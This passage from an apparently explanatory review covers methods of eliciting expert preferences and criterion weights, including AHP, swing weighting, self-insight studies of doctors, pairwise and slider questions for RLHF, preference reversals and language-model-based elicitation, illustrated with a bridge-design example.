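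The scale also affects the weights. The Analytic Hierarchy Process attaches words to its numbers, and "strongly more important" normally means five times as important. Some participants used a different scale, on which the same words meant 2.33 times. Participants used most of the phrases about as often on either scale, though they should have chosen stronger words on the second if they were thinking about the numbers. With two criteria, "strongly more important" gives the more important one a weight of 0.83 on the first scale and 0.70 on the second. On average, the ratio between the weights of the two most important criteria was 3.8 on the usual scale, 2.3 on the other, and about 1.4 with simple importance ratings.

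With the other methods, people made up their own scale. In swing weighting, 62 per cent used only multiples of ten, as did 44 per cent with SMART. Someone weighting two criteria might answer 100 and 80, then give 100, 80 and 50 when a third is added. The ratio of the largest weight to the smallest then rises from 1.25 to 2 because there is another criterion to place. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suggest that people may be using the numbers only to show the order of the criteria.

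Because experts tend to answer in round numbers, the choice of reference item also affects the weights. SMART gives the least important criterion 10 points, so adding 10 doubles the rating. Swing weighting gives the most important criterion 100 points, so subtracting 10 lowers the rating by only a tenth. This probably helps explain why, with four criteria, the largest weight was on average 6.1 times the smallest with SMART but 3.5 times with swing weighting.

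Bottomley and Doyle (2001), in *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods*, tested the reference item more directly. People rated each criterion from 0 to 100, or gave the most important one 100 and rated the rest against it, or gave the least important one 10 and rated the rest against that. Each person did this twice, and Bottomley and Doyle counted how often both sets of weights selected the same option from a simulated set.

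| Reference item | Same option chosen both times |
|---|---|
| Most important criterion at 100 | 91% |
| None | 87% |
| Least important criterion at 10 | 75% |

Starting from 10 is probably less reliable because a 10-point change in one rating shifts the weights more. If the more important of two criteria moves from 20 to 30 while the other stays at 10, its weight rises from 0.67 to 0.75. If the less important one moves from 90 to 80 while the other stays at 100, the larger weight rises only from 0.53 to 0.56. People also liked starting from 10 least. But these percentages measure only consistency, so an expert who overstated safety by the same amount both times would look perfectly reliable.

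Stated weights can also be too even. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen report that in an experiment Schoemaker and Waid published in 1982, direct weights differed less from one another than weights from the Analytic Hierarchy Process, trade-off matching or a statistical analysis of people's judgements. This can change a decision. An engineer with a weight of 0.8 prefers (8, 2) to (6, 6), but if they state a weight of 0.6, the program recommends (6, 6).

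### Whether the choice of method matters

Errors in the weights often leave the recommendation unchanged. In the jobs experiment, all five methods put the same job first for 69 per cent of participants and ranked all three jobs in the same order for 56 per cent. This is fairly reassuring, but with so few jobs, one that is good on most criteria will rank first under almost any weights.

Even a bare ranking of the criteria did quite well. A method called SMARTER asks only for the order and fills in the weights by formula:

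weight of the criterion in place i = (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n) / n

Here n is the number of criteria. With two criteria, the weights are always 0.75 and 0.25, and with three they are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. These weights picked the same job as each of the four methods that ask for points or matches about 77 per cent of the time. Those four methods agreed with one another 80 to 86 per cent of the time, so asking for numbers added some information beyond the ranking, but not much. Wang (2024), in *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information*, builds a whole method on rankings because experts can supply them more easily and change them less.

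People had trouble with trade-off matching, although it looks the most rigorous in theory. Of 373 participants, 35 gave an answer implying that a criterion was worth nothing to them, for example that the highest salary with the worst career prospects was no better than the lowest salary with the same prospects. Another 36 were perfectly consistent, but all of them had made every criterion equally important. Inconsistency roughly doubled when the number of criteria rose from three to five. The task may have suited the method poorly, because people had to imagine small changes in things like job security.

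Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen conclude that practitioners can use any method they like, but preferably more than one so that they can compare the answers. The comparison would reveal errors that differ between methods, but not an engineer's tendency to overstate the importance of safety in all of them.

An expert's patience also matters. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (*Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, 2012) gave 32 students and researchers eight ways to describe their taste in holidays. Rating single properties, such as camping or the Alps, took little effort (1.9 on a scale of 1 to 7). Rating whole holidays took more (2.8), and putting 27 whole holidays in order was the hardest and least popular task. People judged the lists of holidays produced from the two kinds of rating to be about equally good. These results count against the common view that numerical ratings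 are too demanding, at least when the subject is familiar and the properties are few.

In another task, participants moved from holiday to holiday by changing one property at a time until they reached their favourite, then did the same to find their least favourite. For 34 per cent of them, the two holidays had a property in common. This would not normally happen if each property had a fixed value, because the favourite would have the best option for every property and the least favourite the worst. How much these people liked one property depended on the others, which separate ratings can't express. The task took more effort than ordering the properties (3.0 against 2.0), but people liked it fairly well. Pommeranz and colleagues took this as a sign that people will work harder if they can express more about their preferences.

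In a 2006 study by Aloysius and colleagues, people were less accepting of a system when it made them compare criteria with each other instead of rating each separately. The comparisons took more effort and caused more inner conflict, which led people to think the system was less accurate, though its advice was not necessarily worse.

### Whether experts know their own priorities

Better questions won't help much if experts don't know what drives their judgements. To test whether they do, researchers use policy capturing, which *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* describes as a series of judgements on simulated cases whose details vary. A regression then estimates how much each detail affected the judgements, and researchers can compare these inferred weights with the ones the expert states.

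In 1993, Evans, Harries and colleagues studied how 35 family doctors around Plymouth decided whether to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug (*General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*). A computer showed the doctors 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol, each described by 13 facts, and the doctors marked how likely they would be to prescribe the drug. Afterwards they rated how much each fact had counted, from 0 to 10.

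| Fact about the patient | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors for whom the regression confirmed this (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |

Doctors were usually right when they said that a fact made no difference, but they were less reliable when they said that it did. Evans and colleagues think the doctors knew that the facts they called important were medically relevant but couldn't combine so many in their heads. A program can therefore fairly safely drop a criterion that an expert calls irrelevant, but it should be more careful with a long list of criteria that the expert calls important.

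Some of the gap may be statistical, because a regression on 130 cases can miss a small influence. But that can't explain all of it, because the doctors' typical rating was 7 for family history and 9 for cholesterol, while family history's average effect on their decisions was only about a sixth of cholesterol's.

Rheumatologists were also poor at describing how they make judgements. *Inability of rheumatologists to describe their true policies for assessing rheumatoid arthritis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues, 1986) found that the stated policies of 89 specialists accounted for only 39 per cent of the variation in their own judgements of disease severity. This is probably not because the specialists were judging written descriptions, since in *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. I. Rheumatologists' opinions*, judgements of such "paper patients" had a correlation of 0.90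 with judgements of the same patients in person. In a smaller study of two rheumatologists, *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. II. Judging 'current disease activity'* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues, 1983), just three clinical measurements accounted for over 94 per cent of the variation in judgements. The weights on those measurements differed markedly from how the two doctors believed they were judging.

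*Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) examined why the policies doctors state differ from the ones computed by regression from their decisions. The stated policies matched the information doctors chose to look at better than the information they used. A doctor who always checks the family history may sincerely report that it counts, even if it seldom changes the prescription. Harries rejected the idea that doctors have the insight but can't put it into words, and the idea that the regression creates the mismatch. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 family doctors tried to pick out their own policy from a set that included their colleagues'. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one the researchers had computed from their decisions.

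Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, objects that a mismatch need not mean poor self-insight, because either measurement could be at fault. For example, the engineer with a safety limit might say that safety comes first, meaning that they reject any bridge that scores below 4 on safety. If every bridge in the test scores above 4, a regression will show that they care more about cost, which seems to contradict what they said even though both findings are correct.

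Experts may also use different weights for different decisions. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, family doctors in Ireland gave present pain more weight when judging how severe a case of back pain was, and the patient's motivation more weight when judging the risk of future disability. Asked how important pain is, these doctors would have no single right answer unless the question named the decision.

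Some studies have found much better self-insight. *Factors influencing GPs' decisions on the treatment of hypercholesterolaemic patients* (2000) gave 38 Swedish doctors a task like the one in Plymouth, but with real case histories and eight facts instead of 13. Most of the doctors used only two or three facts, and their insight into their own strategies was good. The shorter list may have helped. The doctors who answered the questionnaire may also have been more reflective than the 22 out of 60 who didn't.

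The strongest evidence that people can accurately report their own priorities comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and those inferred from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. The researchers also described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

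Part of the success was easy, because about half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute and only had to name it. Without them, the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Other people, who saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did. This suggests that participants weren't just inferring their priorities from their own behaviour. Morris and colleagues also let their models include shortcuts, such as using only one attribute. A full weighted sum best described only 40 per cent of participants. Older studies had assumed it for everyone, which may have made people seem less self-aware than they were.

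The participants were members of the public making everyday choices, and the researchers told them at the start to notice how they chose. An expert who has made the same kind of judgement for twenty years may no longer notice how they make it. A high correlation also doesn't rule out weights that are too even. As Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen point out, the weights 0.03, 0.27 and 0.70 correlate almost perfectly with 0.31, 0.33 and 0.36.

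Farber (2026) reports a much worse result for food. Only 12.9 per cent of 471 people said the most important attribute was the one that had mattered most in their choices, compared with the 11 per cent expected from guessing among nine attributes. But 27 choices per person are very few for estimating nine weights, so the inferred priorities may be wrong as often as the stated ones.

The size of the errors is more useful to a program than the correlation. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, reported weights differed from inferred ones by an average of 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. If these errors were random and followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 0.15 to 0.26. A stated weight between 0 and 1 would then carry 1.1 bits with the smallest error and 0.6 with the largest, compared with 0.54 for the choice between A and B. These figures are rough, because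 some of the error comes from the inferred weights and some is probably systematic.

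## Asking experts to choose between options

An engineer can choose between two bridges without knowing how much weight they give each criterion, just as the rheumatologists could judge patients without being able to explain how. But to infer those weights from the choice, the program has to assume how the expert used them to choose.

### What a choice reveals

A choice shows which option the expert prefers but not by how much. Engineers with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on safety both prefer A at (8, 2) to B at (3, 7), the first by one point and the second by three. If neither makes mistakes, they will give the same answer however often the program asks this question. To tell them apart, the program has to offer a different trade-off between safety and economy. Between (8, 2) and (6, 7), the engineer with a weight of 0.8 still picks the safer bridge, but the one with a weight of 0.6 switches,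 because the safer bridge is now only 2 points better on safety and still 5 points worse on economy. The program therefore learns how strong a preference is by combining several choices.

A choice also measures only the criteria on which the options differ. Suppose the designs have a third score, for appearance, and the program asks about (8, 2, 5) and (3, 7, 5). The answer shows how safety compares with economy. If the program started with no information that either of those counts more, its uncertainty about the weight on appearance stays the same. If every design in the pool has the same appearance score, no number of choices between them will show how much the engineer cares about appearance, which becomes a problem when someone proposes a bridge with a different score.

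### When the expert can't say which is better

Some experts can't rank the two options they are shown, even as equally good. Programs commonly discard such answers, but Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that they are informative, because they show where the expert's objectives conflict. In the paper, the expert can give four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good ("indifferent"), or they can't be ranked ("incomparable").

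To predict the answer, the model looks at what each objective contributes. For an engineer with a weight of 0.6, A's one-point lead over B consists of a gain of 3 on safety (0.6 × 5) and a loss of 2 on economy (0.4 × 5). The model gives each answer a score:

- For "A is better", the score is half the sum of the contributions, here 0.5.
- For "B is better", it is the same number with the sign reversed.
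- For "indifferent", it is a constant.
- For "incomparable", it is another constant plus a multiple of how widely the contributions are spread around their average.

It then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total to get probabilities. With a constant of 1 for indifference, a constant of 0 for incomparability and a multiple of 0.5, this engineer would answer as follows:

| Question | First is better | Second is better | Indifferent | Incomparable |
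|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) or (3, 7) | 15% | 6% | 25% | 54% |
| (5.2, 4.8) or (4.8, 5.2) | 18% | 16% | 46% | 20% |
| (8, 8) or (3, 3) | 74% | under 1% | 17% | 9% |

When this engineer does pick one of the bridges in the top row, they pick A 73 per cent of the time, the same as under the Bradley-Terry rule. The extra answers distinguish a hard trade-off from a pair of near-copies, which would look much the same if the engineer had to choose one.

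In the bridge example, the program is given each design's scores for safety and economy. Drago and colleagues study a harder problem, in which the program can measure features of each option but has to learn how those features make up the expert's objectives. They prove that comparisons, even with four possible answers, can determine the total utility of every option but not the separate objectives. With two objectives, the answers don't determine which is which or how far apart their contributions are. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives predict the same answers.

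For example, suppose one option's advantages over another on three objectives are 5, −1 and −1. Their sum is 3 and their spread is √24. Advantages of 3, 3 and −3 have the same sum and spread, so the model predicts the same four probabilities, even though the option is worse on two objectives in the first case and only one in the second.

The total is enough to recommend an option to this expert under current priorities. It isn't enough if the priorities change, for example because a new client wants one objective to count double, since the program hasn't identified the objectives. Direct questions such as "Which of these is safer?" could identify them. The theorem also depends on a model that uses only the sum and the spread, and a different model might distinguish more. Drago and colleagues conjecture that four answers can identify only a limited number of objectives under any model.

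The work is theoretical, and using the fourth answer with real experts would raise two difficulties. First, the guarantee on what the program learns gets weaker the more often experts say "incomparable", because the fitting procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best one, and more answers don't remove that part of the error. Second, the model treats every "incomparable" as a real conflict, though an expert might say it because the question was unclear. A follow-up question could at least separate conflict from indifference. If the program raises A's economy score from 2 to 2.5, an engineer who was indifferent should now pick A, while one who was torn will probably still be unable to choose.

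### Where choices go wrong

Experts make the most mistakes when two options are nearly equal. If the decision is between those same two options, each mistake does little harm, because the expert loses only the small difference in utility. Mistakes do more harm when they all go the same way. For example, an engineer who can't tell which of two bridges is safer may always pick the one on the left. The program would infer a preference from this habit unless it put the safer bridge on each side equally often.

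Options that differ on many criteria are harder to judge. A common guideline is that people can compare whole options on at most about five criteria. The figure goes back at least to a 1978 review of conjoint analysis by Paul Green and V. Srinivasan, who put the practical limit at five or six. They worried that overloaded respondents would simplify the task by ignoring the less important criteria. This was a rule of thumb from marketing, where people typically sorted a stack of product descriptions, which is harder than answering one pairwise question. I know of no experiment that shows the limit for experts is five.

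The reason behind the rule has better support than the number, since most of the Swedish doctors and about half of the people choosing homes ignored most of the facts they saw. Suppose bridge designs are compared on ten criteria and the engineer considers only the top three. If the other seven have a weight of 0.05 each, a design that is 5 points better on each of them should gain 1.75 points of utility, but the engineer's answers won't reflect that gain. The program will then estimate weights close to zero for those seven criteria.

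One remedy is to vary only two or three criteria in each question and keep the others equal. Under a weighted sum, equal scores cancel out, so the comparison is still valid. However, the program then needs more questions. Linking ten criteria with three in each question takes at least five questions. The expert also has to believe that the other criteria are equal. If the screen shows only the scores for safety and economy, an engineer may assume that the cheaper bridge is also uglier.

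An expert who considers only one criterion can mislead the program, even when there are only two. Suppose an engineer with a weight of 0.6 on safety chooses between bridges scored (6, 3) and (5, 9). The first is worth 4.8 and the second 6.6, but an engineer who looks only at safety picks the first. Only a weight above 0.86 would justify that choice. If the program began with equal probabilities for the four weights, it would now give 0.8 a probability of 68 per cent, and 88 per cent after a second answer of the same kind. Because the errors are systematic, more questions raise the probability the program gives to the wrong weight, as also happens when an expert keeps overstating a priority.

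Some people do care far more about one criterion than the rest, so such answers are not always mistakes. A program can check by offering a choice between (5.1, 0) and (5, 10), where the first option is slightly better on the favoured criterion and much worse on the other. An engineer who hesitates was probably using a shortcut in the earlier answers.

### How the wording changes the answer

The question "Which do you prefer?" can mean several things. An engineer might think option A is better engineered, but expect option B to cause fewer arguments with the client and intend to build B. Interpreting the answer correctly requires knowing which of these judgements the engineer is giving.

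Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could steer people towards one interpretation. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour.) Participants learned the rules of a delivery game, in which a vehicle gains and loses points as it drives towards a goal, then compared pairs of short paths. The researchers considered three ways in which people might judge a path:

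- By points gained: the path with the higher score during the clip is better, even if the vehicle is heading the wrong way.
- By quality of decisions: the path whose moves came closest to the best possible ones is better.
- By expected result: the path that gives the best total is better, counting both the points gained and what the driver can expect from where the path ends.

The last two always agree when the outcome of every move is certain, but they can differ when chance is involved. For example, buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins.

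The researchers asked the control groups "Which path do you prefer?" They asked other participants "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to steer them towards points gained, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to steer them towards decisions. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, they also tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to bring out the expected result. Some participants instead saw the calculated figures next to each path or were trained to calculate them. The table shows whether people's answers fitted the intended interpretation significantly better than the control group's.

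| What the researchers changed | Points gained | Quality of decisions | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the calculated figures | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Trained people, then used the same game | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Trained people, then used a new game | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Reworded the question | Yes, slightly | No | Not tested |
| Reworded the question, game with chance | Not tested | No | No |

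Showing people the figures had a clear effect, but this is only a proof of concept, because a program that could calculate the figures would already know the person's priorities. Training worked within one game, but the effect disappeared when people practised calculating the quality of decisions and then had to learn a second game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, and note that untrained people already judged mostly by the quality of decisions, which left less room for improvement.

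Rewording the question had a significant effect on only one of its four targets. Asking which path to start with also had a significant unintended effect, moving answers towards the quality of decisions instead of the expected result. A designer therefore can't assume people will read a question as intended. These results are tentative because each wording group had only nine or ten people. The tests also compared individual answers, and answers from the same person are not independent, so the effects may be less certain than they look.

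Training people to choose the way a program's model predicts doesn't always help the program learn. In one study, people trained to compare options by points gained gave answers that fitted the model better, but a program that learned from them drove well less often than one that learned from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to a weakness in the model, which can fail to determine the right behaviour.

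The stated aim is to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. The experiment could distinguish the two because everyone had been taught the same scoring rules. With a real expert, nobody knows the true priorities, so training that makes the answers tidier might also replace the expert's judgement with the designer's. Naming the decision in the question ("Which of these would you build on this site?") is safer, because it removes an ambiguity without teaching the expert how to answer.

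### Asking how much better

The simplest addition to a choice is an "about equal" answer. It saves the expert from guessing, and the program can infer from it that the two utilities are close. A slider lets the expert also show how strongly they prefer one option.

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, 2021) developed a slider that runs from −1 (strongly prefer one option) through 0 (no preference) to 1 (strongly prefer the other). They assume that its position is proportional to the difference in utility, until the difference is large enough that the person pushes the slider all the way. Suppose the largest difference between any two bridges is 5 points and two engineers both use the full range. The first, with a weight of 0.6, prefers A by one point and sets the slider to 0.2. The second, with a weight of 0.8, prefers A by three points and sets it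 to 0.6, so a single answer can distinguish the two engineers even though both would have chosen A.

People don't place a slider exactly. For their user studies, Wilde and colleagues assumed a random error with a standard deviation of 0.35, based on pilot trials. With that much error, the engineer with a weight of 0.6 would put the slider on B's side about a quarter of the time. A forced choice between A and B gives 0.44 bits with the same error and the usual four weights. Adding an "about equal" answer, used whenever the slider would have been nearer the middle than either end, raises this to 0.48 bits, while the slider gives about 0.7.

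The figure of 0.7 bits is correct only if the program knows how boldly the engineer uses the slider. Suppose one engineer pushes the slider three times as far as another would for the same weight. With a weight of 0.6, the bolder engineer puts the slider at 0.6, which is where the other would put it with a weight of 0.8. The method therefore has to learn how boldly each person uses the slider as well as their weights, which uses up some of the extra information.

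In simulations of a driving task with ten criteria, the slider beat the three-answer choice regardless of how the program chose its questions. When it chose them by information gain, the match between the learned and true weights after 20 answers was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the three-answer choice, where 1 is perfect. But the simulated drivers placed the slider with an error of 0.1, much less than the researchers assumed for people.

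In the user studies, 18 and 14 participants taught a robot arm to serve a drink. They considered which drink to serve, which way a nearby pan faced, whether the arm passed over or behind the pan, and how high and how fast the arm moved. Each person answered ten questions in each format. The questions were random in the study with 18 participants and chosen by information gain in the study with 14. In both studies, the preferences learned from slider answers predicted ten further answers significantly better. Those ten were also slider answers, which may have favoured the method that had learned from the same format.

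When participants watched the movement the robot had learned, they didn't clearly prefer the slider's result. The three-answer choice scored slightly higher than the slider with random questions and slightly lower with chosen ones, and neither difference was significant. Participants also found the slider harder to use and no more expressive. Wilde and colleagues consider this difficulty minor compared with the gain in learning. That is reasonable if answers are scarce, but the gain was in prediction, and the studies don't show that the slider made the robot behave better for people.

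Bıyık's (2022) thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, covers sliders again, along with other kinds of comparison. It uses the same driving and drink-serving tasks, so it probably presents the same studies and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### Comparing more than two options

A question can also offer a larger set. With four bridges there are six pairs, and the answer settles some or all of them:

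| What the expert reports | Pairs settled | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| The best | 3 of 6 | 4 |
| The best and the worst | 5 of 6 | 12 |
| A full ranking | 6 of 6 | 24 |

Asking for the best and worst of four options looks like a good compromise, because it leaves out only the comparison between the middle two, which is often the closest and least reliable.

The program can learn from such answers by extending the Bradley-Terry rule. It raises e to the power of each option's utility, and an option's chance of being picked as best is its share of the total. For an engineer with a weight of 0.6, the bridges (8, 2), (6, 4) and (3, 7) have utilities of 5.6, 5.2 and 4.6, so their chances are 49, 33 and 18 per cent. For a full ranking, the program treats the expert as picking the best option, then the best of those that remain, and so on. This engineer would rank all three bridges in order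 of utility only 32 per cent of the time, so the program shouldn't assume that a ranking matches the order of the utilities.

The extended rule handles near-copies badly. An engineer with a weight of 0.6 picks B over A 27 per cent of the time. If the program adds an exact copy of A, the rule lowers B's chance to 16 per cent because it counts the copy as a separate option. A real engineer would treat the two copies as one bridge and pick B as often as before. The program would take those choices as stronger evidence for economy than they are. Larger sets therefore need clearly different options, which also makes them harder to compare. Long rankings also take more effort, as the holiday study showed.

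Experts can also compare groups of options. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that arranges clips of a robot's behaviour in a circular chart, with similar clips next to each other. The user selects two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. The program marks the comparisons with the most uncertain outcomes, but the user can ignore these suggestions.

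Ten people who used reinforcement learning in their daily work tried this screen and an ordinary pairwise one, for 21 minutes each. They were teaching a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right.

| | Pairwise | Groupwise |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences recorded in the same time | Baseline | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that contradicted the true goal | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average score of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

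The difference in scores is large, but with only ten participants the researchers don't claim it is statistically significant. The groupwise screen produced the better robot in seven of the ten sessions. Participants rated the groupwise screen more efficient and more useful but harder to use, and one of the most successful participants called it "more cognitively demanding".

The number of recorded preferences rose more than the experts' contribution did. When a user prefers a group of five clips to a group of three, the program records five pairs, each made of one clip from the larger group and one from the smaller. All five pairs come from one judgement, so they aren't independent. The program doesn't record all 15 possible pairs because Kompatscher and colleagues found that doing so often left the robot stuck with poor behaviour.

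Their simulations show that a pair taken from a group comparison can be less useful than a pair compared directly. When every method used the same number of recorded pairs, groups chosen by the program did significantly worse than ordinary pairs. Groups chosen by the simulated user did best, though not significantly better than ordinary pairs. This suggests that much of the benefit of group comparisons comes from the user seeing all the options and deciding which to compare. But the simulated user chose groups using the options' true scores, which no real user can see.

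Everyone in the human study was also told to prioritize movement to the right and use height as the tiebreaker, so the study tested how quickly and accurately people can apply a stated rule to groups of clips. An engineer who is still working out how much safety is worth may find it much harder to choose between two groups of bridges, especially if each group contains some designs they like and some they would reject.

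## Which kind of question works better, and what happens when they are mixed

An engineer can answer a direct question and a pairwise question carefully and without error, and still give answers that no single weight explains. Suppose the engineer does the trade-off matching described earlier and decides that the bridge at (8, 2) is exactly as good as one at (3, 6). Five points of safety are then worth four points of economy, so the weight on safety is 4/9, or about 0.44. At that weight, B at (3, 7) beats A at (8, 2) by about half a point. But when asked to choose between A and B, the engineer picks A because it is safer and safety matters most to them. Under the weighted sum, that choice requires a weight on safety above 0.5.

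Response noise could explain one conflict like this. It is a poor explanation when most people have the same conflict in the same direction.

### Careful answers that disagree

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the classic case in 1971, using bets. A typical safe bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both pay a little under $4 on average. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, which psychologists call a preference reversal. Of the 173 people in the first experiment, 127 priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet, and the opposite reversal was much rarer. A common explanation is that people focus more on the prize when they set a price than when they choose, because the price and the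 prize are both amounts of money.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, a reprint of a 1988 paper, found a similar conflict without any bets. One of their problems compared two road safety programmes. The first would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, and the second would leave 570 and cost $12 million. Choosing the first therefore means paying about $614,000 for each extra casualty prevented. About two thirds of the people asked to choose picked the first programme. Other people saw the same figures with one number missing, and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally good. Fewer than one in twenty of them gave a number that implied a preference for the first programme.

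This is the prominence effect, in which the most important criterion counts for more when people choose than when they match. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extended it to other kinds of answer. People gave the most important criterion more weight when they said how strongly they preferred an option, as in choosing, and less when they gave an equivalent amount of money, as in matching. Ratings fell in between. If that holds generally, adding a slider to a pairwise question gives the program more information about strength of preference but won't remove the extra weight on the most important criterion.

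*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* offers the hypothesis that the effect depends on the task's goal, with people giving the main criterion more weight when they have to tell options apart than when they have to make them equal. An engineer choosing between bridges A and B needs a reason to pick one, and "it's safer" is a good reason, whereas an engineer adjusting an economy score until the two bridges are equally attractive has to think about how much economy is worth.

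Researchers disagree about what such conflicts mean. Some think people have no stored weight and construct their preferences while answering, so a different question produces a different preference. Others think one of the answers is mostly a mistake. Schmidt and Hey argued in 2004 that errors in pricing cause many preference reversals and that errors in choosing play a minor part. Their explanation is plausible for bets, where setting a price is a strange task, but less so for the road programmes, where random errors would have to move nearly everyone to the same side.

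A program therefore shouldn't treat either answer as the engineer's true preference just because of the question's format. It could instead point out that the matching answer favours B while the choice favours A, and ask how much safety should count here. The engineer may discover that they picked A out of habit, or that they gave safety too little weight when they adjusted the economy score.

The prominence effect also makes the two kinds of question hard to compare. Most researchers score a method by how well it predicts people's later choices. If those choices lean towards the main criterion, a method that learns from choices will reproduce that lean and score well, while a method that learns from stated weights will score worse because it lacks the lean.

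### Prices against choices

Hey, Morone and Schmidt (2007), in *Noise and Bias in Eliciting Preferences*, tried to separate random error from systematic bias. They had 24 people at the University of York value lotteries with prizes of £0, £10, £30 and £40, in five sessions on five different days. Everyone chose between the lotteries in 28 pairs, three times over. They also put three kinds of price on each of the 56 lotteries:

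- a buying price, as a bid in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid
- a selling price, in an auction that works the same way in reverse
- a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is exactly as good as the lottery.

The researchers played out one randomly selected answer from each person for real money, under rules meant to give people an incentive to answer honestly. For the certainty equivalent, they drew a random amount. If the person's stated value was no higher than that amount, they received the money. Otherwise, they played the lottery. The average payment was £34.17, so people had a reason to take the task seriously.

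Hey and colleagues then fitted a utility curve to each person's answers and estimated the typical random error of each method and the bias of each kind of price. They left out two people whose answers exactly followed the lotteries' average winnings. The table gives medians calculated from the individual results of the remaining 22 people. Its last two columns show the chance of ordering two lotteries correctly from one choice and from comparing two stated prices.

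| Method | Typical random error | Right order when the lotteries differ by £1 | Right order when they differ by £3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | £1.70 | 72% | 96% |
| Certainty equivalent | £3.36 | 59% | 76% |
| Selling price | £3.74 | 61% | 78% |
| Buying price | £4.88 | 58% | 72% |

Choices did better partly because a choice involves only one error, in judging the difference between two lotteries, while comparing two prices involves an error in each price. Buying prices were also badly biased. People who bid nothing for a lottery valued it at about £8 on average, according to the fitted curves. The certainty equivalents had little bias on average, about £1.40 at most, though the bias was large for some individuals.

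The advantage of choices over certainty equivalents and selling prices is not firmly established, since the differences in random error were significant only at the 10 per cent level. The average errors were also much closer than the medians (£3.59 for choices and £3.78 for certainty equivalents), and the average for choices excludes one person whose choices fitted the model so badly that the estimated error was over £95,000. For 8 of the 22 people, at least one kind of price was more reliable than a choice when the lotteries differed by £1. A program that could find out early which kind of question suited each person would do better than one that used choices for everyone.

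The analysis assumes that choices have no bias of their own. Hey and colleagues found no significant bias in anyone's choices, but they measured it against the same expected-utility model, so they would have missed any bias that the model could fit. They also compared the methods on ranking two given lotteries, which a choice does directly. Prices have the advantage of covering more pairs, since the 56 prices rank all 1,540 possible pairs of lotteries, while the 28 choices cover only 28.

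Of the three, the certainty equivalent is the closest to asking an engineer a direct question about bridges. An engineer giving a weight on safety has no rival bidders, so they have no reason to adjust their answer strategically, as people do in an auction. The finding most likely to carry over is the modest one that numbers people come up with from scratch are noisier than choices, even when people are paid to be accurate.

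### Questions in ordinary language

A language model can ask open-ended questions, such as "What do you like to read about?", and make some use of any answer. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with pairwise questions in a test on news articles. Their method, OPEN, uses a language model to handle the text and Bayes' rule to do the calculations.

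GPT-4, the language model in the study, first lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. The program starts with a Gaussian prior on each feature's weight, centred on zero and wider for higher-ranked features, because readers probably differ more on those. Every question compares two imaginary articles with two features each, which allows 45 kinds of article and 990 pairs. The program picks the pair with the highest information gain, and GPT-4 turns it into a plain question with an invented example of each article. After the reader answers, the program uses the Bradley-Terry rule to update a sample of possible weights.

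About 40 people tried each version. They answered questions for five minutes. Then they saw the headlines and openings of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles and chose between the two in each pair. The score was the improvement in predicting those choices, added up over the five minutes so that early improvements counted for more.

Which kind of question worked better depended on how the predictions were made. When GPT-4 made them from the conversation, open-ended questions did far better than pairwise ones, including the pairwise questions that OPEN had chosen. This makes sense, because an answer like "I love cooking but never read about sport" covers two features, while a list of A's and B's is hard to turn into weights without calculation. When the linear model calculated the weights, OPEN's pairwise questions did best of all. They also beat pairwise questions that GPT-4 had written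 without any calculation.

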